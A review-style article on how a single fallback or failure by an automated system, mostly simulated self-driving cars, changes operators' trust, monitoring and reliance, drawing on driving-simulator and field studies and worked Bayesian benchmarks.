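# How a single visible fallback changes operators' reliance on AI systems

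## Fallbacks, failures and how reliance is measured

A fallback is a system's switch from normal operation to a safer mode. For example, an automated car that develops a fault may warn its driver, slow down and stop on the hard shoulder. After the driver has taken the wheel for a while, the car may offer to drive again, and the driver then has to decide how closely to watch it. Other systems fall back by handing control to a person, withholding advice, refusing a request or passing the task to a weaker model.

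Kraus (2019), in *The more you know*, staged this stop in a driving simulator at Ulm University in Germany. The 31 volunteers in the first of two experiments held driving licences, were about 24 years old on average, and had little experience of driver assistance. In the main drive they played Tetris on a tablet while the car drove, but they remained responsible for supervising it and could take control at any time. Nobody told them why the car had pulled over, so they had to judge from the stop alone whether the car was bad at driving or just being careful.

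An operator, meaning anyone who supervises or uses a system and can override it, has to judge when the system is wrong. Stepping in at those times protects against errors, but stepping in when the system is right loses the benefit of using it. Seeing a fallback could improve that judgement or worsen it. Most of the relevant experiments used lay volunteers, not trained operators, and many showed them a plain error instead of a fallback, so the findings may not hold for trained operators or for fallbacks.

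### Fallbacks and failures

A failure is a wrong output or action by the system, whether or not anyone notices. The failure is silent if the system gives no sign of it. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) cites lawyers who unknowingly filed a court brief with six cases that a language model had made up. A failure is signalled if the system reports it, as when a car drifts over the lane marking and then sounds an alarm. In a fallback, the system changes mode, ideally before anything has gone wrong.

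The boundary between fallbacks and failures is less clear in the literature. Kraus calls the stop on the hard shoulder a "malfunction" because a fault inside the system caused it, and contrasts it with a "system limitation", where the car reaches conditions outside its design and hands over in a controlled way. But the simulated car did nothing wrong on the road, so by the definitions above its stop was a fallback, though it revealed a fault.

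A halt in a live traffic lane is not a safe stop, even as part of a fallback, because the lane is not a low-risk place. Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, reported on two deadly US crashes in which Teslas stood still in live lanes with driver assistance engaged. Tesla redacted the reasons, so outsiders cannot tell whether the systems were attempting a fallback or failing.

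The main forms of fallback make quite different demands on the operator:

| Form | What the system does | What the operator has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover request | Signals that the driver must resume control | Look up, grasp the situation and drive |
| Safe stop | Halts in a low-risk place | Little at once; later, decide whether to let it drive again |
| Abstention | Withholds an answer or recommendation and gives notice | Decide the case alone or find other advice |
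| Refusal | Declines to carry out a request | Judge whether the refusal is sound, then rephrase, drop the task or do it another way |
| Switch to a weaker model | Passes the task to a less capable model | Notice the switch and check the output more carefully |

In driving, one form of fallback can follow another. According to BSI, the British standards body, the reasons for a fallback include mechanical breakdown, failure of the automation, departure from the conditions it was designed for, and the driver's failure to answer a takeover request. An ignored request can therefore end in a stop. Engineers also use the word a little differently. FAME's *Driving automation fallback* (2025) reproduces the ISO definition, in which the fallback is the response itself, either a person taking over the driving or the system reaching a "minimal risk condition".

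At Level 3 of the usual scale of driving automation, the car drives itself under certain conditions but needs a "fallback-ready user" who can take over when it issues a request. FAME's *In-vehicle fallback-ready user* (2025) gives the example of a car in motorway congestion that meets emergency crews sending traffic to the exit after a crash. The car issues a takeover request, and the person in the driver's seat becomes the driver. FAME's *DDT fallback-ready user* (2025) adds that this person must also respond to evident failures of the vehicle. Level 4 and 5 systems do not assume that such a person is available. According to 蔺 (2026), in *L3级自动驾驶系统须配驾驶人接管监测*, China's new mandatory standard, due to apply from July 2027, sets out when and how a car must carry out its minimal-risk strategy and requires Level 3 systems to monitor whether the driver is able to take over.

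Compliance means acting when the system signals, while reliance means carrying on with something else because it has not signaled. A takeover request tests compliance directly, but what the driver does in the quiet period afterwards matters more for silent failures, which happen without a request.

### Trust, reliance and the loop between them

Trust is the operator's attitude towards the system, and reliance is what the operator does, such as following its output, leaving it in control or no longer checking it. The distinction owes much to Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, which defined trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. In their account, beliefs about the system influence trust, trust influences the intention to rely on it, and the person acts on that intention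 if circumstances allow.

According to Lee and See, whether trust leads to reliance also depends on workload, perceived risk, self-confidence and the effort of engaging the system. A tired driver may leave automated driving on after losing some faith in it, while a driver who trusts it completely may not have time to switch it on. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that people may also rely on a system to save time or to find out what it can do. Trust ratings therefore may not match behaviour, and a lower rating after a fallback does not establish that anyone began to supervise differently.

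Over-reliance and under-reliance also describe behaviour. Over-reliance means following the system, or not checking it, when it is wrong. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew let it drift off course for 24 hours after its navigation system malfunctioned, until it ran aground. Under-reliance means rejecting or not using the system when it is right. Their example is paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and lost the benefits. Appropriate reliance means relying on the system when it is right and not when it is wrong.

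Lee and See describe a feedback loop. Operators observe how the system performs, which changes how much they trust it and therefore how much they rely on it. Their reliance then determines what they observe next.

How much operators rely on a system affects what they can learn about it. If a system highlights possible targets on a screen, an operator can compare its suggestions with the raw picture even without acting on them. But an operator can see how well a system controls a pump or steers a car only by letting it do so, and a driver who switches the automation off after one stop gets no further evidence about it. Lee and See suggest that this may be one reason why trust fails to recover fully when a system's reliability improves. High trust can also persist, because people check a trusted system less often and may miss its occasional faults. This is called complacency when the monitoring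 falls too low.

The loop also magnifies small differences in initial trust. Suppose two drivers see the same stop, but one starts out slightly more trusting. That driver re-engages the automation, watches it perform well and trusts it more. The other drives manually, learns nothing new about the automation, and after a week may trust it much less than the first driver does.

For the timing of these changes, Lee and See draw on experiments with simulated plants in which the automation developed faults, so the events were failures and not fallbacks. Trust neither collapsed at once nor recovered at once. A first-order differential equation described the pattern, and in its simplest form it reads

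dT/dt = (P − T) / τ

where T is current trust, P is the level of trust that the performance now on view would support if it continued, and τ sets how slowly the person adjusts. Take a driver who closes half the gap on each trip and starts at 80 on a scale of 100. One bad trip, worth a P of 40, brings trust down to 60. If the following trips are good again and P returns to 80, trust climbs to 70, then 75, then 77.5. This is an acute fault, and recovery needs no apology or explanation, only further use. With a chronic fault P stays low and trust goes on falling, until, Lee and See add, operators understand the fault and learn to work around it. The equation supposes that the driver keeps observing. Someone who has gone back to manual driving has no new P to learn from.

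### How researchers measure both

Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, sort measures of trust into self-reports, behaviour and physiological signals. Researchers usually measure trust through self-reports. Kraus, for instance, paused the simulation after every overtaking manoeuvre and asked drivers to rate five to seven statements on a scale from 1 to 7. Repeating the ratings is useful because a single questionnaire at the end of a drive could miss a drop in trust and its later recovery. Kohn and colleagues warn that infrequent ratings are poorly suited to measuring a changing process.

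Measures of reliance depend on the task. For advice on yes-or-no decisions, an experiment by Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Trust is the Same*, offers a convenient template. They recruited 300 lay participants online to predict, from the records of 15 university students, whether each student would graduate or drop out. An AI system gave a prediction for every student and was wrong about 4 of the 15. Participants received no feedback on their answers. In half of the groups, they answered before seeing the advice and could then revise their answer.

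In an invented example, one participant in such a group gives a first answer that matches the AI's on 9 cases and differs on 6. The participant then switches to the AI's answer on 3 of those 6.

- The agreement rate is the share of final answers that match the advice: (9 + 3) / 15 = 80 per cent.
- The switch rate is the share of initial disagreements in which the person moves to the AI's answer: 3 / 6 = 50 per cent.

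The switch rate is the more telling of the two, since on 9 of the 12 agreements the AI changed nothing.

For numerical estimates, researchers measure reliance with the weight on advice, which is (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate). Someone who first guesses that a journey will take 40 minutes, hears 60 from the system and settles on 45 has given the advice a weight of (45 − 40) / (60 − 40) = 0.25. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it fully. If the advice equals the first guess, researchers exclude the case because the formula would divide by zero.

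A person who supervises a machine usually has no estimate to revise, so experimenters record how the person monitors the machine and intervenes. A driver who looks at the road for 240 seconds of a ten-minute automated drive has a monitoring share of 40 per cent. After a safe stop, the driver might look for 360 seconds, a share of 60 per cent. Manual takeovers are easy to count, but experimenters need to separate requested takeovers from unrequested ones. A driver who takes the wheel on request is complying, so only unrequested takeovers suggest that the driver was unwilling to leave the car in control.

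None of these figures reveals whether the reliance was appropriate. For that, one needs to know when the system was right. The invented participant's 15 cases divide as follows:

| | Followed the advice | Rejected the advice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 9 (appropriate) | 2 (under-reliance) | 11 |
| AI wrong | 3 (over-reliance) | 1 (appropriate) | 4 |
| Total | 12 | 3 | 15 |

The over-reliance rate is the share of wrong advice that the person followed, 3 / 4 = 75 per cent. The under-reliance rate is the share of right advice that the person rejected, 2 / 11 = 18 per cent. The appropriate reliance rate is the share of all cases in which the person followed right advice or rejected wrong advice, (9 + 1) / 15 = 67 per cent. Somebody who followed the AI blindly would have a higher appropriate reliance rate, 11 / 15 = 73 per cent, but an over-reliance rate of 100 per cent. Blind agreement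 scores well on the combined measure whenever the system is mostly right, which is a reason to report the two error rates separately. These rates can be imprecise when they are based on few cases. With four wrong cases, one different decision changes this person's over-reliance rate by 25 percentage points.

The table has other limits. It records only results, so a person who accepts correct advice without checking it lands in the same cell as one who checked it thoroughly. An abstention fits in neither row, because there is no advice to follow. Ibrahim and colleagues observe that a language model's answer may be partly correct or a matter of opinion, in which case someone must first decide what "AI right" means.

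### When a fall in trust is a correction

Suppose now that the same participant sees the system fail or fall back, and then works through 15 more cases of the same kind. The agreement rate drops from 80 to 53 per cent. That drop could come about in very different ways:

| | Before the event | After: selective caution | After: general suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed (of 11) | 9 | 8 | 5 |
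| Wrong advice followed (of 4) | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Agreement rate | 80% | 53% | 53% |
| Over-reliance rate | 75% | 0% | 75% |
| Under-reliance rate | 18% | 27% | 55% |
| Appropriate reliance | 67% | 80% | 40% |

In the middle column, the person has learned from the event to catch errors, but also rejects a little more good advice. In the right-hand column, the person rejects more good advice and still accepts as much bad advice as before. Neither the agreement rate nor a trust rating could distinguish these two cases on its own.

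A fall in trust can also make it more accurate or less accurate. Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the system can do, overtrust when it exceeds that level, and distrust when it falls below it. If a car completes 95 of 100 trips without help, a driver whose expectation drops from 100 to 95 has become more accurate, while one whose expectation drops from 90 to 80 has become less accurate, even if both report lower trust on a questionnaire. In *Human Trust in AI*, a survey of economic experiments, Irlenbusch (2026) argues more generally that use or acceptance alone cannot show whether trust is calibrated, and that behaviour has to be compared with evidence of how trustworthy the system is. Experimenters have that evidence in a simulator because they programmed the faults. It is harder to get on the road, although new UN regulations require manufacturers to monitor and report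 how automated vehicles perform after deployment (UN News, 2026).

A single overall level of trust may also be the wrong thing to compare. Lee and See use "specificity" to mean how far a person's trust follows particular functions of a system and particular moments instead of the system as a whole. In his second experiment, Kraus told some drivers in advance that glare from large white surfaces, such as the side of a truck, could confuse the sensors and trigger the stop. A driver who knows this has reason to watch closely beside a white truck but no new reason to worry on an empty road. That driver's average trust over the whole drive might hardly change.

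## Trust and monitoring after one handover or safe stop

In driving simulators, lay drivers usually trust a car less after one takeover request, safe stop or failure, but usually regain that trust within minutes if the car then drives well. The drop has been modest after a harmless safe stop and larger after a dangerous failure, but it is unclear how much the warning and the danger each matter. Researchers know less about what drivers do afterwards, such as how closely they watch the road, than about how they answer questionnaires.

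### Takeover requests and a signalled safe stop

All 31 drivers in Kraus's first experiment received two takeover requests, and 16 of them also experienced a safe stop in between. They began the 23-mile motorway drive manually and then switched on the automation, which overtook slower traffic seven times. The first takeover request came after the second overtaking manoeuvre. Drivers steered for a short while, rated their trust and went back to automated driving. Later, the 16 drivers saw and heard a warning, and the car made its safe stop. They then drove manually for a while before the automation took over again. For the other 15, the car overtook as before. Both groups received the second takeover request after the seventh manoeuvre.

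Mean trust, on a scale from 1 to 7, developed as follows:

| Time of rating | Drivers with a safe stop (16) | Drivers without one (15) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first takeover request | 5.53 | 5.51 |
| After the request, during manual driving | 5.35 | 5.21 |
| After the next overtaking manoeuvre | 5.69 | 5.33 |
| After the safe stop, or an ordinary manoeuvre | 5.06 | 5.22 |
| After the next overtaking manoeuvre | 5.74 | 5.49 |
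| After the seventh manoeuvre | 5.99 | 5.72 |
| After the second request, during manual driving | 5.80 | 5.12 |
| After the return to automated driving | 5.50 | 5.02 |

The first takeover request briefly lowered trust. Across both groups, trust averaged 5.52 before the request, 5.28 during the manual driving that followed, and 5.52 again after the next overtaking manoeuvre.

The safe stop had a larger effect. Trust fell from 5.69 to 5.06, then returned to 5.74 after one more manoeuvre. After the seventh manoeuvre, trust did not differ significantly between drivers who had experienced the stop and those who had not.

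Some of the drop after the stop may come from the questionnaire. For this measurement, Kraus used seven statements about trust instead of the usual five, and added questions about the car's reliability, predictability and competence. Kraus suspects that the extra questions made people more critical. But the drivers without a stop answered the same questions, and their trust fell by only 0.11 points, compared with 0.63 in the other group. The difference of about half a point is only a rough estimate of the stop's own effect, because Kraus tested the shape of each group's trust curve separately and did not test whether the two curves differed.

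Trust did not recover after the second takeover request. In both groups, it fell during the manual driving and was lower still at the final rating. Repeated requests may reduce trust for longer than a single request does. But Kraus took only one rating after the car had resumed driving, at the end of the session, so trust might have recovered over the next few miles. That rating also used the longer questionnaire. Both groups still trusted the car slightly more at the end than they had just before the main drive, when the averages were 5.04 and 4.88.

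All the drivers had already received a takeover request and sat through a safe stop during practice. Drivers meeting these events for the first time might be more shocked. Kraus's second experiment gives some reassurance, because the trust of 11 drivers who had not practised the stop fell from 5.60 to 5.13 and then recovered to 5.55. But they did know that the car had a safe mode for malfunctions. All the stops were harmless, and Kraus did not report how closely drivers watched the road afterwards.

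### Two swerves without warning

In *How Can I Trust You?*, Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025) recorded behaviour as well as trust, but they studied failures rather than fallbacks. Their 40 drivers had an average age of 32 and little or no experience of automated driving. The simulated car drove itself at Level 3 along 33 kilometres of motorway, so drivers could watch YouTube on a tablet, although they remained responsible for safety. In the last of three 15-minute drives, the car twice swerved into the neighbouring lane for about 20 seconds. Half of the drivers experienced the swerves roughly two and four minutes into the drive, and the other half roughly ten and twelve minutes into it.

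Eight times per drive, an experimenter asked the driver over an intercom to rate their current trust in the system from 1 to 7. Eye-tracking glasses recorded how much time the driver spent looking at the video and at the road.

Trust fell immediately after the first swerve. It was already rising again ten seconds after the second swerve ended, and it recovered fully before the drive ended. This evidence comes from the 20 drivers with early swerves, because the others had less than three minutes left after their second swerve.

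Trust took longer to rebuild than to fall. Ebinger and colleagues' explanation is that a swerve immediately contradicts a driver's mental model (their understanding of what the system does and why), but revising that model takes time. Lee and See's equation offers a simpler explanation. Suppose a driver's trust starts at 6 and would eventually fall to 1 if the car kept swerving. If trust drops to 4 after 20 seconds of swerving, the equation's time constant, τ, is about 39 seconds. Once the car drives straight again, trust takes about 90 seconds to return to 5.8. That is more than four times as long as the fall, even though the driver adjusts at the same rate throughout. Slow rebuilding is therefore weak evidence that drivers were revising their mental models.

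Monitoring also rose after the first swerve, then fell as drivers went back to the video. At the end of the drive, it did not differ significantly from the beginning. Ebinger and colleagues had expected monitoring to fall more slowly than it rose, just as trust recovers more slowly than it falls, but they found no such lag. They could have missed faster changes because they analyzed one-minute intervals, which are three times as long as a swerve. With 19 drivers, they could also have missed a small but lasting increase in monitoring.

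It is debatable whether these drivers were right to relax. The car had left its lane twice within a few minutes, the experimenters had told them nothing about its limitations, and a few minutes of steady driving are weak evidence that a car will not swerve again. Ebinger and colleagues see the period of low trust mainly as a loss, because drivers miss the benefits of automation, and they suggest helping drivers recalibrate. *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (2026) lists what information would justify a recovery of trust as an open question. It recommends judging recovery by what drivers later delegate to the car, as well as by their immediate reactions.

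The drivers had also seen the car misbehave before. In the second drive it had drifted slightly towards the lane marking four times, in heavy rain, and drivers believed that half of their pay depended on how well they drove. They reported much lower trust than in the uneventful first drive, and they behaved accordingly:

| | First drive (low risk) | Second drive (high risk) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean trust (1 to 7) | 5.72 | 3.77 |
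| Share of time spent looking at the video | 42% | 27% |
| Manual takeovers per driver | 1.3 | 3.3 |

Trust and behaviour changed together here, but the rain, the drifting and the money also changed at the same time, so the figures do not show how much the drifting contributed. The experimenters told drivers that each drive used a different version of the system, but some wariness may still have carried over into the third drive.

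Ebinger and colleagues also tested whether the timing of a failure matters. They expected an early failure to do more harm, because drivers would understand the car less well at that stage. Trust fell by an average of 30.9 per cent after an early failure and 34.6 per cent after a late one, and the difference was not statistically significant. But individual reactions varied widely, with standard deviations of 27.4 and 20.5 percentage points. With 20 drivers in each group, the standard error of the difference is

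√(27.4²/20 + 20.5²/20) ≈ 7.7 percentage points

The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 19 points more harm from late failures to about 12 points more harm from early ones. The experiment had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if the true gap was about 22 points or more, two thirds of the average loss. Even the "early" group had spent half an hour in the simulator with automated driving. The result does not show that timing is irrelevant, and it has little bearing on failures that come after months of use.

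### The same hazard with and without a signal

Average trust fell by about 11 per cent after Kraus's safe stop and by about a third after Ebinger's swerves. Signalled fallbacks may reduce trust less than unsignalled failures, but neither study compares the two directly. Every event in Kraus's experiment was signalled, and the swerves were not. Unlike the safe stop, the swerves were also hazardous, because the car left its lane at motorway speed. Kraus's drivers had practised the stop and rated their trust after some manual driving, whereas Ebinger's drivers had not practised the swerves and first rated their trust ten seconds afterwards.

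To isolate the effect of a signal, Mishler (2019), in *Whose Drive Is It Anyway?*, compared responses to the same hazard with and without one. The participants were 122 psychology students, about 20 years old on average. Each student completed seven short simulated drives and filled in a trust questionnaire after each one. They had to keep their hands on the wheel and their feet by the pedals throughout, as a Level 2 system requires. At the end of the fourth drive, roadworks blocked the lane. For 38 students, the car changed lanes safely by itself. For 42, it beeped three times as a request to take over, about six seconds before it would reach the roadworks. For another 42, it drove on towards the roadworks without warning.

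Of the students who received the takeover request, 98 per cent avoided a crash, compared with 38 per cent of those who had no warning. Both groups trusted the car less than the students whose car had handled the roadworks by itself. Average trust was somewhat lower after the silent failure than after the takeover request, but the difference was not significant. Mishler also could not establish that the two events had equivalent effects, so it remains unclear whether the request affected trust. The two groups' ratings of the system's usefulness at the end of the session did not differ significantly either.

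The request to take over prevented nearly every crash but still lowered trust. Mishler suggests that drivers who do not know why a car is handing over may take the request for a failure. The students also had only six seconds to look up and change lanes, so they may have felt that the car had left them with an emergency. An earlier request, or one that gave a reason, might have lowered trust less.

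Trust recovered more slowly than in the other two experiments. It rose over the next three faultless drives, which lasted five or six minutes each, but did not return to its earlier level and barely changed over the last two. The wording of the questions may partly explain the difference. Mishler told students to rate the system across all the drives, while Ebinger and colleagues asked about trust at that moment. A driver may feel quite safe on an empty road and still remember that the car cannot cope with roadworks, so momentary trust could recover quickly while overall trust recovers slowly. Many of Mishler's students had also crashed, which is more memorable than stopping on the hard shoulder.

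Correa-Jullian, Han and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Trust in Automation on Safety Outcomes*, found that drivers trusted an automated car more after it had warned them about a fault. They analysed data from 50 drivers aged 19 to 39. In each of four simulated drives, the car developed the same fault and began to follow the vehicle ahead too closely. In two of the drives, once the car was less than five seconds from a collision, a message told the driver to brake. The other two drives had no message. Trust averaged 4.66 out of 7 after drives with the warning and 3.90 after drives without it. The difference was about 1.1 points in light traffic but only about 0.5 points in heavy traffic.

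Several things could explain why this result differs from Mishler's. Each driver experienced the fault both with and without a warning, which makes the comparison more sensitive than one between separate groups. The trust score averaged three questions, one of which asked how well the driver understood the system, so a warning could raise the score without making the driver trust the car more. The message also appeared when the car was already too close, so it signalled a failure in progress, whereas Mishler's takeover request was a fallback.

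Before the session, 74 per cent of drivers agreed that they would feel safe in an automated vehicle, but after the four faults only 28 per cent did. Their preference for always keeping manual control did not change significantly. Correa-Jullian and colleagues had no comparison group that drove without faults, so part of the change could have come from the simulator. Because every driver experienced all four faults, the experiment cannot show how trust recovers after one.

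Driver assistance can also give false alarms. In a simulator experiment by Azevedo-Sa, Jayaraman and colleagues (2020), the system sometimes missed obstacles and sometimes raised false alarms, and the misses reduced trust more. This fits the idea that people mind a missing warning about a real hazard more than an unnecessary warning. But a missed obstacle is also more dangerous than a false alarm, so here too the difference in trust may not come from the signal alone.

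People may change how they behave with an automated system without changing how they rate their trust in it. Payre, Perelló-March and Birrell (2023), in *Under pressure*, had 37 drivers work on a word search while a simulated car drove itself. In one drive, the turn signals silently failed as the car overtook. In another, a ransomware message demanding £200 appeared on the touchscreen. The car kept driving normally in both cases and issued no takeover request. Questionnaire trust scores did not differ significantly between the drives, but 24 drivers went back to the word search after the ransomware message, compared with 32 after the silent failure. Nine drivers took control after the message and six after the silent failure, but this difference was not significant. One of the nine crashed about four seconds after the message appeared.

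Neither of these events was a safe fallback, and a blackmail message is more alarming than most takeover requests. Drivers may also have overlooked the missing turn signals.

### Handovers on real roads

Field studies have examined handovers more than safe stops, and mostly the first few seconds. Gershon, Mehler and Reimer (2023), in *Driver response and recovery following automation initiated disengagement in real-world hands-free driving*, followed 14 drivers who each used a Cadillac with Super Cruise for a month. Super Cruise is a Level 2 system that steers and controls speed on mapped motorways. Drivers may take their hands off the wheel but must keep supervising. The system initiated 265 disengagements over 5,514 miles of use, or about one every 21 miles. In most of these, the car stopped steering but kept controlling its speed.

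The median share of drivers' glances directed at the road fell from 91 per cent in the ten seconds before a disengagement to 69 per cent in the ten seconds after. Glances at the instrument display rose from 14 to 25 per cent, probably because drivers were trying to find out what the car was doing. They had at least one hand steadily on the wheel after about 1.5 seconds, but Gershon and colleagues found that their attention to the road took 6.1 seconds on average to begin recovering. Drivers also looked less at the centre console and their laps, so they were paying attention, but partly to the instrument display when they should have been watching the road.

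This appears to conflict with the simulator finding that drivers watched the road more after a swerve. But a swerve is visible through the windscreen, whereas a handover comes with a message on a display. The time scales also differ. Ebinger and colleagues averaged monitoring over whole minutes, which would hide a few seconds of looking at the instruments. A handover might therefore draw drivers' eyes away from the road at first but still make them more watchful over the next few minutes. The Cadillac study cannot test this because it examined only the ten seconds after each event. Its drivers also averaged 19 disengagements each, so few of the events were their first.

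Drivers can also misunderstand which tasks are theirs after a handover. Kim, Novakazi and Karlsson (2025), in *Is conditionally automated driving a bad idea?*, observed 16 drivers on a public highway in Gothenburg, Sweden, in 2022. Their test car offered manual driving, Level 2 and a simulated Level 3, in which a hidden driver in the back seat controlled the car. After leaving Level 3, drivers were sometimes confused about which mode the car was in. A driver who wrongly believes the car is still at Level 3 may watch the road too little, even if the handover has lowered their trust.

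## How far one event should change reliance, and how far it does

We need a benchmark for how much can be learned about a system from a single event to judge whether the drivers in the simulator experiments changed their trust by the right amount. The benchmark below is only an illustration and uses invented numbers.

### What one failure should change

Suppose a system gets a fixed share of cases right, and an operator estimates that share from experience. A Beta distribution can describe the operator's belief with two numbers, which work roughly like counts of past successes and failures. An operator with a Beta(18, 2) belief expects the system to be right in 18 / 20 = 90 per cent of cases. Each further success adds 1 to the first number, and each failure adds 1 to the second.

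An operator with a Beta(90, 10) belief also expects 90 per cent, but on the strength of five times as much experience. One failure affects the two operators differently:

| Expected reliability | Newcomer, Beta(18, 2) | Experienced operator, Beta(90, 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the failure | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| After one failure | 85.7% | 89.1% |
| After ten more successes | 90.3% | 90.1% |

In general, if a belief rests on n cases, the next case changes it as follows:

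new estimate = old estimate + (outcome − old estimate) / (n + 1)

The outcome is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The more cases an operator has seen (n), the less one case matters, so a failure should matter more to a newcomer.

Both operators need nine successes to get back to 90 per cent. If they had thought the system 99 per cent reliable, they would need 99 successes. Kraus's drivers regained their trust after one more overtaking manoeuvre, which is very quick by this standard. But the comparison treats the safe stop as a failure, and the drivers may have been right not to see it as one.

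A change in belief does not always justify a change in reliance. If all errors are equally serious, an operator who cannot tell which answers are wrong should follow the system as long as it is right more often than they are. An operator who is right 80 per cent of the time when working alone should keep following it after the failure, whether they are new to it or experienced. An operator who is right 88 per cent of the time should stop if they are new, because they now estimate the system's accuracy at 85.7 per cent, but continue if they are experienced.

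The benchmark also assumes that the system's reliability never changes and that all cases are alike. After a software update, the old record is less relevant, so a new failure should count for more. A failure at roadworks should count for more at the next roadworks than on an open road.

### What a fallback should change

A fallback is not a wrong answer, so it should not simply count as a failure. Take a system that would be right on 90 of 100 cases. Suppose it falls back on 15 of them, including 8 of the 10 that it would have got wrong. Its coverage, meaning the share of cases it answers, drops to 85 per cent. Its selective accuracy, meaning its accuracy on the cases it does answer, rises to 83 / 85 = 97.6 per cent. If it picked the 15 cases at random, it would lose coverage and gain nothing:

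| | No fallback | Well-aimed fallback | Random fallback (on average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases answered | 100 | 85 | 85 |
| Right answers | 90 | 83 | 76.5 |
| Wrong answers | 10 | 2 | 8.5 |
| Selective accuracy | 90% | 97.6% | 90% |

An operator who learns that a system has a well-targeted fallback should expect it to handle fewer cases itself, but have more confidence in the answers it gives. Even this system falls back unnecessarily in 7 of 15 cases, so an occasional unnecessary fallback is weak evidence of a bad design.

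One fallback alone does not reveal how well the system aims. Suppose an operator thinks it equally likely that the fallbacks are well aimed or random. Both kinds of system fall back on 15 per cent of cases, so seeing it happen once does not favour either, and the operator should expect a selective accuracy of 93.8 per cent before and after. But the operator may find out what the system would have done:

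- If it would have been wrong, the fallback was needed. That is true of 53 per cent of well-aimed fallbacks and 10 per cent of random ones. The probability that the system aims well rises from 50 to 84 per cent, and expected selective accuracy rises to 96.4 per cent.
- If it would have been right, the probability falls to 34 per cent and expected selective accuracy to 92.6 per cent.

Drivers rarely get this information, because once they have taken the wheel they cannot see how the car would have handled the situation. A fallback may also reveal a fault, as Kraus's safe stop did. The operator then has reason to expect more trouble until someone repairs the fault.

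Many AI systems abstain when their confidence in an answer is low, so how people respond to fallbacks may depend on whether they can learn how reliable that confidence is. No experiment in this section tested responses to fallbacks directly, and a later section covers abstention. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), Li and Steyvers studied how people interpret an AI system's stated confidence. Steyvers writes in *Human-AI Interaction*, a summary of the experiment, that 200 participants repeatedly predicted whether the AI was correct. Depending on the group, the AI's confidence was on a standard scale, too high, too low, or reversed (higher confidence meant lower accuracy).

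Li and Steyvers inferred the participants' beliefs with a model that is linear in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds that an answer is right:

log-odds of perceived accuracy = b + w × log-odds of stated confidence

Here b is general trust in the AI, and w is how strongly the person responds to its confidence. At the start, b averaged 0.60 and w averaged 0.69. With these values, the formula puts the average participant's estimate of the AI's accuracy at about 65 per cent when the AI reported 50 per cent confidence, and 89 per cent when it reported 90 per cent. Participants therefore began by overestimating the AI's accuracy when its confidence was low, though individuals varied widely. With experience, their beliefs came closer to the AI's actual accuracy.

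By contrast, *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) reports an experiment in which users had difficulty detecting that an AI's confidence was miscalibrated, and their reliance on it was less appropriate as a result. The paper also links the problem to worse decisions. Li and Steyvers's participants may have learned more because their only task was to predict whether the AI was correct. *Too Sure for Our Own Good* reports that well-calibrated confidence scores improved decision accuracy by 20 per cent in an experiment with 184 people solving logic puzzles.

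### How people weigh successes and failures

*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) measured how trust changed after each piece of advice. Its 75 participants, about 23 years old on average, looked at 150 pictures and then completed 40 memory tests. In each test they chose which of two pictures they had seen before, received a recommendation from an automated aid, and made a final choice. They then learned whether that choice was right and rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70, 80 or 90 per cent of the time, depending on the group, and it failed by giving wrong recommendations rather than by falling back.

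| First choice | Advice | Final choice | Mean change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

Wrong advice changed trust about three times as much as right advice. This difference does not prove bias, because the benchmark has the same asymmetry. If an operator believes that a system's reliability is m, a failure should move that estimate m / (1 − m) times as far as a success, because the rarer outcome is more informative. The ratio is 2.3 at 70 per cent reliability, 4 at 80 per cent and 9 at 90 per cent. However, trust ratings are not estimates of reliability and need not follow the same arithmetic.

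There is clearer evidence of bias when the participant was right at first and the aid was wrong. Participants who stuck to their answer lowered their trust by 3.7 points, while those who switched to the wrong answer lowered it by 5.0, even though the aid had made the same kind of mistake. Yang and colleagues call this outcome bias, the tendency to judge the same decision more harshly when it turns out badly. They found no such effect when the aid's advice was right, where the difference between 1.6 and 1.9 was not significant.

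Outcome bias could matter for oversight, because a harmless failure may be just as informative as one that causes an accident. A car that swerves into an empty lane has the same fault as one that swerves into traffic. If drivers forgive the harmless swerve too readily, they miss a chance to respond to the fault before it causes an accident.

Yang and colleagues also found a contrast effect, in which people judge the aid against their own performance. Correct advice raised trust more when the participant's first choice had been wrong. Wrong advice lowered trust somewhat more when the first choice had been right, but this difference was only marginally significant. Yang and colleagues treat the effect as a bias, though it may be partly reasonable, since advice is more useful when the operator would otherwise have been wrong. Drivers might also lose more trust when a car hands back control in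 a situation they find easy, but the experiment did not test this.

*Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (Guo and Yang, 2020) turns the Beta benchmark into a model of how individual people behave. Instead of adding 1 for every event, the model adds a personal weight, wₛ, to the first number after a success and another, w_f, to the second number after a failure. Predicted trust is still the first number divided by the sum of both. Guo and Yang tested the model on 39 people, aged 24 on average, who steered four simulated drones while checking their pictures for threats. The drones' threat detector was sometimes wrong, and participants rated their trust after each of 100 trials.

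For most participants, failures had a larger weight than successes. This is a genuine departure from the benchmark, which weights them equally. It also affects where trust settles in the long run. If a system's reliability is r, predicted trust approaches

r wₛ / (r wₛ + (1 − r) w_f)

With equal weights, this equals r. With weights of 20 for a success and 50 for a failure, Guo and Yang's example, trust in a system that is 90 per cent reliable settles at 78 per cent. Someone with these weights would go on trusting the system too little however long they used it, if their ratings mean what they appear to mean.

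In this model, as in the benchmark, an early failure changes trust more than a later one. Ebinger and colleagues found no such difference for swerving cars, but their estimate was imprecise.

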